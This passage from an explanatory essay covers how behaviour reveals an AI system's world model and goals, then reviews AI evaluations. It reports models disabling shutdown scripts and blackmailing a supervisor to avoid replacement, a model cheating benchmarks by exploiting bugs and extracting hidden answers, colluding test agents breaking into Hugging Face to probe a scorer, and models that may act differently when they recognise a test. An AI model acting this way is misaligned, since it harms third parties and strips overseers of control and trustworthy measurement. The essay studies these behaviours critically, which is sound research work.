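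In their example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The table gives two world models the AI might have. Both divide patients into five equally common types, which the observer cannot see. Each pair of numbers is the outcome with treatment 0, then with treatment 1.

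| Type of patient | Natural blood pressure | Outcomes as observed | Model A, pressure set to 1 | Model B, pressure set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models match all the data, and with either one the AI would normally choose treatment 1. Now suppose the patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. An AI with model A would still choose treatment 1, but an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0. The observer could not work out which to expect by observing more ordinary patients, however many.

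Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if he can rule out all but one. Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision after someone fixes a variable, such as blood pressure, at a set value. In the simplest case, the AI has no other information about the patient. The data show what happens to patients who already had a blood pressure of 1, but for everyone else the AI's model could predict anything. The observer can therefore rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the worst case of another treatment.

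In the example, 40% of patients have a natural blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them, so its average outcome is 0.4 if it fails for everyone else and 1 if it works for everyone else. Treatment 0 works for half of the same patients, so its average outcome is between 0.2 and 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. But the data do narrow the possible advantage of treatment 1 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

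If 90% of patients had a natural blood pressure of 1, the data could be enough. Suppose treatment 1 worked for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 30%. Treatment 1's overall success rate would be at least 0.72 and treatment 0's at most 0.37, so the AI would certainly not choose treatment 0. The data can be enough only if the new situation resembles what the observer has already seen. In this simple case, where the treatment does not affect blood pressure, more than half of the patients must already have the level that the drug imposes.

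Other theorems in the paper show how this depends on what the observer and the AI know. Data from several environments narrow the range. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can rule out nothing, whatever he has seen before. Bellot and colleagues also consider whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have had the same outcome if he had belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense, and also with it believing they are very unfair.

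The assumption that the observer can measure what the AI is trying to achieve is strong. Bellot and colleagues relax it by supposing that the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well. The lower limit on treatment 1's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's idea of health relates to the measured outcome, the limit falls to −1, and the observer can no longer infer anything about the AI's choice from its behaviour.

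### Does good control require a model?

Bellot and colleagues assume that a system has a world model, but it would be better to infer one from the system's success. In 1970 Roger Conant and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby published a theorem that seemed to allow this inference, under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title were literally true, anyone who saw a thermostat keep a room at 20 degrees could conclude that the thermostat contained a model of the room.

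According to *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021), the theorem shows only that a regulator that is optimal and free of unnecessary randomness is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then chooses its output from that state. Equivalent here means that the two give the same outputs, as the two-state and four-state lamps do, so the regulator need not work out the state internally.

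Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *General agents contain world models*. Conant and Ashby's "model" is just the fixed rule that assigns an action to each state, and this rule could assign the same action to every state. A heating system that gave full power in frost, half power on mild days and none in summer would count as a model of the weather. So would a heating switch fixed at "off" in a place where "off" was always the best setting.

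johnswentworth proposes a repair based on an information bottleneck. If an agent has to pass what it learns about a system through a narrow channel, such as a small memory, this can force it to build a model. The idea is easiest to see when the agent doesn't yet know which task it will face. It cannot store a finished answer, so it has to store something from which it can work out many answers.

Kennaway argues that an ordinary thermostat contains no model of the room. He defines a model as a part whose signals relate to each other in the same way as the things outside they correspond to, so that one could use it for prediction. A thermostat has a sensor reading and a rule for using that reading to control the heat, and neither predicts anything.

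A comparison with a heating system that has no feedback supports him. Suppose this system measures the temperature the room would have without heating and supplies the missing degrees. In the hard frost from the earlier example, that temperature is −1.7, so the system supplies 21.7 units of heat and the room reaches 20 degrees. This works only if the correct effect of each unit is built in. If someone fits radiators that are twice as effective, the system still supplies 21.7 units and the room reaches 41.7 degrees. The thermostat with a gain of 30 would keep the room at 19.3 degrees with the old radiators and 19.6 with the new ones. It doesn't need a built-in value for their effect, because it adjusts the heat until the error is small.

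The thermostat arguably embodies some knowledge, because its designer knew that heat warms a room. Wired to a cooler instead, it would make a warm room warmer or a cold room colder without limit, so its rule carries information about its environment. But if that is enough to count as a model, almost every device that works contains one, and we learn little about the mechanism by finding one. Researchers have not agreed on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, since people apply it to predictive models, video generators and learned simulators.

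Control engineers have a more exact result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. Suppose a controller senses only the error and reduces it to exactly zero while a disturbance continues. The controller now receives no signal but still has to produce the output that cancels the disturbance, so it must contain something that can generate an output of that shape by itself.

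A steady frost is a constant disturbance. Kennaway's controller can cancel it because the controller changes its output until the error is zero, then holds it there. It cannot fully cancel a daily temperature wave, because its output would have to keep changing while the error was zero. If the outdoor temperature swings 5 degrees above and below its average every 24 hours, and each degree of error changes the output by 5 units an hour, the room temperature will still swing by about 0.26 degrees either way. A controller containing an oscillator with a 24-hour period could remove this error completely.

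An observer who saw the error vanish under a daily wave could therefore infer that the controller contained such an oscillator, if they knew that it had no outdoor sensor or other source of the same wave. But real measurements can show only that an error is small, and a simple controller with a high enough gain could make it just as small. The oscillator would also model the weather's rhythm, not the room. The simpler thermostat is consistent with the principle too, because it never brings the error to zero.

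Good timing can also lead an observer to infer an internal model where there is none. Parker and colleagues suggest that people tracking a target see it slightly ahead of its true position. Suppose they see it where it would be in 0.2 seconds if its velocity stayed the same. When the target moves back and forth once every two seconds, the perceived target runs about 0.18 seconds ahead of the real one, as if they had predicted the wave, even though the rule uses only the target's current position and velocity.

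Hiding the target could help separate the explanations. A person with a model of the wave could still turn back at the right moment, while the speed rule alone would have no input. But success would show only that people can use a model when they need one. They might still use the simpler rule when they can see the target.

### What an agent with many goals must contain

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. The proof does not cover a system like a thermostat, which has only one kind of goal.

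Their proof gives a procedure for doing this. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 30% of the time. The observer doesn't know this figure, but wants to find out whether the robot's behaviour depends on it. He offers the robot a choice of two ways to succeed:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *r* times
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *r* times

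The robot can't control how often the door opens, so its best choice is the button for the likelier result. With *r* = 2, the chance of success is 38% with red and 62% with blue, so a perfect robot presses blue. With *r* = 3, red has a 65% chance, so it presses red. The observer can find where the robot switches from blue to red by raising *r* one step at a time, and can then infer that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the robot would switch at *r* = 30, and the range would narrow to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

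The observer can do the same for every action in every situation, which gives him a complete model of how the environment responds. He never needs to see the robot push the door. For imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error of each estimated probability:

error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

*P* is the true probability, and *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle. The failure rate *δ* is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success can fall below the best possible chance, so an agent with *δ* = 0.1 always achieves at least 90% of that chance. If *δ* = 0.1 and *P* = 0.3, the error is at most 0.23 when *n* is 10, 0.07 when *n* is 100 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,000.

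The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that fell short of the theorem's requirements. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

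A second theorem shows that an agent needs no such model if it only has to achieve the best immediate result. It needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work. Even if the agent is perfect at these tasks, an observer can't use its behaviour to put any useful limits on the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent contains a world model only in the sense that its policy encodes one. They do not prove that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the correct button for every goal would pass the test without using anything that looked like a model of a door. Similarly, the firing rates in Marom and colleagues' robot contained information about obstacles that the robot's program never used. The theorem is therefore good evidence about what information an agent must have, but weak evidence about how the agent stores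 or uses it.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as *δ* is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door.

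Cifuentes also found simpler questions for agents that do not act at random. The observer can ask the robot to choose between having the door open once and having it stay shut *s* times in a row. If the door has a 30% chance of opening, a perfect robot will prefer having it stay shut three times in a row (34%) to having it open once, but will prefer having it open once to having it stay shut four times in a row (24%). From those two answers alone, the observer can tell that the chance of opening is between about 28% and 32%.

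Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that cannot fully see the state they are in. Even a robot that could not see whether the door had opened would have to know the probability to choose the right button. It could achieve the goal without ever finding out that it had, because the goal refers to what the door really does. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a robot that observed nothing could be perfect without knowing anything about the door. The proof also assumes the agent can take as long as it likes, and he thinks the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

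An earlier theorem concerns changes in the environment instead of changes in the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, for almost all environments, an agent that still chooses well under a large enough set of interventions on the variables around it must have learned, at least approximately, which variables cause which. Their method is similar. They mix two interventions in different proportions, find the proportion at which the agent changes its decision, and use many such switching points to work out the causal graph and its probabilities.

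This is a stronger requirement than achieving many goals in one environment. If two things always change together within a single time step, an agent can predict the results of its actions without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the direction of causation only if someone may set one of them from outside.

### Why a thermostat is not a counterexample

These theorems do not apply to the thermostat, so it can work well without a model of the room and still not refute them. Its only goals are different settings of the same dial, and nobody can ask it to choose between a red and a blue button according to which result is likelier. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains that in this line of work, researchers recover the model by giving the agent different tasks or environments and comparing what it does. A thermostat follows almost the same rule each time, with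 a different value of *r*.

Richens and Everitt's theorem excludes the thermostat for another reason. It covers only decisions that do not affect the environment that determines their success, such as a diagnosis that is either right or wrong, whereas a thermostat changes the temperature by which we judge it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The thermostat still does not qualify, because it lacks the general ability to adapt that these theorems require. It copes with new radiators by sensing their effect, but it would fail if a change reversed the sign of the feedback.

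The medical AI does not contradict the positive results either, although the observer could not recover its world model. He had only seen it choose well for ordinary patients, which models A and B both allowed. If he also knew that it would choose well with blood pressure fixed at 0, at 1, or at any mixture of the two, its choices in those cases would reveal more of the model. Bellot and colleagues ask what follows from success in the environments already observed, while Richens and Everitt consider success in a large range of new ones.

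Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning works out a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and an environment, and their procedure works out the environment from a policy and a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows how much inverse reinforcement learning and the new procedure depend on the agent's competence. For example, if a chess player may be playing to lose, his moves do not reveal what he wants.

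An agent can have a model without being competent, however. A robot that always pressed the button for the less likely result would switch at the same value of *r* as a perfect one, so its choices would reveal the same information about the door. Richens and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for an agent that acts consistently with its own beliefs, whether or not they are true. The same questions then recover the probabilities it acts on. If the robot thought that the door opened 60% of the time, it would switch at *r* = 6, and an observer who assumed it was competent would get the wrong figure for the door.

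## What do unwanted actions in AI evaluations show about the system?

The proofs about agents with many goals assume that an observer can ask the agent any question. People who test AI models have less evidence, because they run a limited set of tasks, count the successes and look for unwanted actions. Each result also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and scoring. The tester's choice of where to draw Simon's boundary between a system and its surroundings can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

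### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each row corresponds to a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

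| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Both columns describe the same model, so the gap of 36 to 81 points in each row comes from the harness. The model still solved the puzzles itself, but the adapter let it reuse work it had already done.

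We cannot divide the score into separate contributions from the model and the harness, because the two interact. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one with the adapter. The adapter's scores are so close to 100% that they have almost no room to improve, so they are not enough on their own to show that reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's performance.

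ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the other to measure how well a model does with the tools its own maker built for it. Both are reasonable measurements, but scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score, which many people compared with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol and one the harness cannot explain.

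OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's score depended on the harness. In its tests, Sol solved all six levels of one game when the harness kept the model's reasoning and compressed its history. No leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. A low score with the Standard harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

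### Counting the runs in which a model cheated

Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) got three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs, depending on how it scored cheating, because the model cheated often. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

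| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Each treatment makes a different guess about how Sol would have done without cheating, which nobody observed. METR's standard method counts the cheating attempts as failures, which underestimates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures how often Sol gets a result past the scorer, which might interest someone worried about fraud but is a poor measure of programming skill. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. It would also overestimate Sol's ability if Sol tended to cheat on the tasks it found hardest.

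METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

The cheating is also evidence about the model, since METR detected it more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. But METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so this rate, like the ARC-AGI-3 scores, describes a model in a particular setting.

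### Models that disabled their own shutdown

The best-studied unwanted action is resistance to being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer they were running on. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working on the problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 runs.

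Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sometimes disabled the script, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Critics replied that the models had conflicting instructions, since they could not both solve all the problems and let the computer shut down. In response, Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown even if they had not finished, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs.

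Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar test to find out why this happened. They worked mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the way to allow it is to request the next problem | 100% |
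| As above, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance mention, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit the answers early, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean that it sabotaged the script in the other 93% of runs. They also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and both models always complied, though no failures in 500 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. They concluded that the original behaviour came from ambiguous instructions, and that this test could provide little evidence of a wish to survive.

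Palisade agreed that survival was not the best explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown, but did not think ambiguous instructions were enough to explain it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Most models then resisted less often, but the resistance rate of xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade thought the most likely cause was that some models learn in training to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully.

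*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives different figures from Palisade's later paper, which covered thirteen models. Without a special instruction, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4, and the strictest wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. The difference from the 97% may be due to where the instruction was placed. Palisade had found earlier that models resisted more when it moved the same instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

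These results support the DeepMind researchers on one point, that the wording has a huge effect. But ambiguity cannot explain why models reacted so differently to the same words. Claude 4 Opus and Grok 3 never resisted shutdown in Palisade's first experiments, even without an instruction to allow it. The difference must come from the models, just as the differences in how people solved Simon's letter puzzle came from the people. Palisade's explanation fits this, though Palisade has not traced the behaviour to any particular training.

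### Finishing the task or staying on?

In the terms of the Test for the Controlled Variable, these models may have been controlling either the completion of the task or their own continued operation. If they were controlling task completion, disabling the script was an output that cancelled a disturbance, and staying on was a side effect. If they were controlling continued operation, the extra maths answers were the side effect. Palisade's original test could not separate the two because a shutdown in the middle of the task disturbs both. Marken had the same difficulty with the gap and the angle in his tracking experiment. The remedy in both cases is to disturb one variable without disturbing the other.

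A shutdown after the model has submitted its answers stops the model from running but doesn't interfere with the task. All three models complied every time, which is strong evidence that they didn't reliably protect their own continued operation. Their behaviour when threatened with being wiped and replaced is weaker evidence, because the threat came with a very clear instruction to comply, which could have outweighed a mild preference for staying on.

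When Palisade warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", all the models it tested resisted shutdown more. The warning should make no difference to a model that is only trying to finish its maths problems, so this result is evidence against that explanation. But the warning was also implausible and could have come from a film, so the models may have been continuing a familiar story about a machine fighting for its life. Palisade itself thought that the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

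A tester could also run the reverse experiment, blocking access to the remaining problems while promising that the computer would stay on. A model that protects its task should try to get around the block, while one that protects only its own operation should not.

Anthropic's researchers came closer to isolating an aversion to replacement in a different test. As Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the models had no assigned goal and the replacement shared their priorities, but most still resorted to blackmail. Trying to finish an assigned task cannot explain this, but the researchers could not say how much of it came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests,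 or suspicion of the setup.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to measure self-preservation separately from the merits of the decision. They showed each model the benchmark scores of two AI systems, an installed one and a slightly better candidate, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered once as the installed system and once as the candidate. They counted it as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the installed system in the first role and replacing it in the second. In 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 had the highest, at 77.7%.

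Because the scores were identical, the swap shows that the assigned role affected the answer. The model could have been trying to survive, or it could have been playing the part it was given, as a lawyer can argue either side of the same case. More reasoning reduced the effect. The rate for one small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 85.6% to 41.6% when it could reason before answering, which would be surprising if the model were using its reasoning to protect itself.

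Models have also acted to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers considered several explanations for this, including imitation of human loyalty in the training data and a general aversion to harming other agents. An AI's concern for its own survival would not by itself explain such behaviour. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a study of a very small model, rightly treats a choice to keep running as shutdown avoidance within its benchmark, not as proof of a motive.

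### When the model can check who is asking

A model may ignore a shutdown message because it can't verify that the message came from someone with authority. This is sensible for an agent that reads files and web pages, where anyone could plant such a message. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) distinguished this explanation from resistance to shutdown by letting models check a digital signature on the request.

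One study inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on programming tasks. It tested seven models with six different requests at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 trials in total. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, both coding benchmarks, and in 1.4% of trials using recordings of real developers' conversations.

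Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues tried the same requests as plain text and hid one of them in files and query results that the models read during a task. The right response to the hidden request was to ignore it. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature available | Ignored a genuine request, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
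|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first and third columns suggest that Fable 5 was careful about who was asking, while Gemini tended to stop for almost anyone. In the middle column alone, Fable 5 looks much less obedient than Gemini. A system might comply with a genuine request because it respects the operator or because it habitually obeys any text that looks like an order, and only the planted requests distinguish between these explanations.

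Doubt about the sender does not explain all the failures to comply, since about 61% of those in the developers' conversations came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. Some evidence fits the idea that models try to finish their tasks. Of the six requests, the one that said the task had been cancelled produced the least resistance in all three sets of recordings, and cancellation removes the reason to finish. Kimi treated a warning about its token budget, which also told it to stop, as a reason to apply its fix quickly. But the six requests differ in several ways at once, so comparing them isolates the cause less well than moving the shutdown to the end of the task.

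The models in the benchmark trials were also continuing histories that other agents had produced, and the testers did not execute the models' commands. The experiment therefore measures what a model tries to do next, not whether it could have prevented a real shutdown.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was real and unplanned, so investigators had to infer the agents' aim from records. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. An obvious guess is that the agents were looking for the answers.

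After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged instead, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of an unauthorised message board, which one agent had set up and about 1,200 agents later used.

Their strongest evidence is the order of events. Within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says it took them less than four hours. They attacked Hugging Face more than two days later. They already had the answers, so they had little reason to steal them. But they had a reason to study the scorer, because they expected it to read their transcripts and reject any flag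 obtained in the wrong way. They might have learned how it did this from records of other ExploitGym runs.

The messages support the same conclusion. By 10 July most of them were about ways to trick the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. Activity on Hugging Face dropped after the agents found nothing useful about scoring there, but this is weaker evidence because many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time.

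The scorer did not check transcripts in the way the agents expected. An observer who knew only how the scorer really worked would have found the agents' behaviour senseless, and might have looked for a stranger motive. To explain a system's action by its surroundings, an observer needs to know what the system registers about them, just as Kennaway's observer needed to know that the thermostat registered warmth and not candles.

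Some agents may have joined the project without sharing its aim. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it quickly. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate with other agents could have contributed. An agent that joined because others asked it to might join a project with a different aim for the same reason.

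Wijk and colleagues report three limits on their evidence. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, although Sol was one of the models involved and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, apparently in small tests. The investigators also could not run new experiments on the main model, an internal research model responsible for about 95% of the agents, so they could not vary the test to see whether its behaviour changed.

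An experiment could test this by telling the agents exactly how the scorer works. If they mainly wanted to understand it, this should remove most of their reason for the attack. Removing the impossible tasks might prevent even more attacks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had such tasks.

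### A warning from research on apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that research on *scheming*, the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, was repeating the mistakes of earlier research on apes. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tried to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded Nim's exchanges with the trainers and analysed them statistically, but found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, much as von Osten had prompted the horse Clever Hans. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

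Summerfield and colleagues blame four things for the field's long mistake:

- excitement about an astonishing hypothesis
- few safeguards against researchers' own hopes
- anecdotes without baselines or control conditions
- no clear theory of what would count as language, or of what else might explain the signs

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming. In one well-known study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that it could disable oversight, but it is poor evidence of a *propensity*, a tendency to do so without being pushed. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions, explicit hypotheses and less use of words that imply human motives. They say they want better methods because they take the risk of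 scheming seriously.

The shutdown dispute supports much of this. Palisade's first result was striking, but control conditions were needed to show how much it depended on the wording and on the unfinished task. One of Palisade's researchers has conceded that finding a behaviour once does not explain it, and that it matters how many prompts the researchers tried first. He added that Palisade found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

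The comparison with apes also has weaknesses. AI researchers can wipe a model's memory and repeat a conversation a thousand times with one word changed, which Terrace could not do with Nim. Many of the newer studies include the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, such as Migliarini and colleagues' swapped roles and Biyani and colleagues' planted requests. A mistake about Washoe's "water bird" meant crediting her with an ability she lacked, but a model that disables a shutdown script has done so however we describe it. The criticism applies to claims about why the model acted, and to predictions that depend on those claims.

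### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. The test itself then becomes part of what the model responds to. Testers may not know which features of a task reveal that it is a test, just as Clever Hans's questioners did not know that they were giving him cues.

Suppose a model ignores 1% of shutdown requests when it classifies the situation as a test and 10% when it classifies it as real. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests. Testers would measure a rate of 1.9%, but the rate in real use would be about 9.6%, five times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

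Tests can also overstate how badly a system would behave in real use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply at once in the DeepMind researchers' test, its responses raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of cases. It failed less often when instructed in advance to allow the shutdown, but the same possibility came up in 89% of those failures. If Gemini was treating the message as a puzzle to get round, it might resist less in real use. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, by contrast, models misbehaved more when they stated that the situation was real. Testers therefore cannot assume that real behaviour is worse than test behaviour and adjust their figures upwards.

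Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models could very reliably tell test transcripts from ordinary conversations when asked. This ability does not mean that a model will consider whether it is being tested without a prompt, or act on its conclusion. But METR observed substantial awareness of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment during its tasks.

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. In October 2026 Biyani and colleagues reported that independent judges found shutdown tests built from real developers' conversations significantly less recognisable than those built from benchmark tasks. If models behave better when they recognise a test, we might expect them to resist shutdown more often in the realistic tests. Qwen's rate of resistance rose from 0.9% on SWE-bench tasks to 6.1% in the realistic tests, and Kimi's rose from 0.3% to 1.8%,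 but DeepSeek's fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, and the other four models never resisted. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and software also differed and the judges' ability to recognise a test may differ from that of the tested models.

Evaluation awareness also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice any worse tendencies. METR also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model would produce a clean record, but so would a badly behaved model that recognised every test and behaved well during it. By the likelihood-ratio rule, a clean record therefore cannot help us choose between the two. It is still evidence against the hypothesis that the model behaves badly and cannot recognise tests.

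### When the mechanism matters

An action can be dangerous whatever its cause. Once a model has disabled a shutdown script, the operator can no longer use that script, whether the model was protecting itself, finishing its maths or solving what it treated as a puzzle. The break-in harmed Hugging Face even though the agents were only trying to understand a scorer. Someone deciding whether to use the same model again, in the same harness and for similar work, mostly needs to know how often such actions happen.

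The mechanism matters when the situation changes, because past behaviour may fit several explanations that predict different things in the new setting, as with the medical AI whose patients began taking a second drug. Thorstad argues that Palisade's experiments do not show that future models would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. None of the models was causing serious harm, a single task is a narrow basis for a general claim, and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. These are good reasons not to predict resistance confidently, but nobody has shown that resistance falls when more is at stake, so it is not safe to assume that future models would accept shutdown either.

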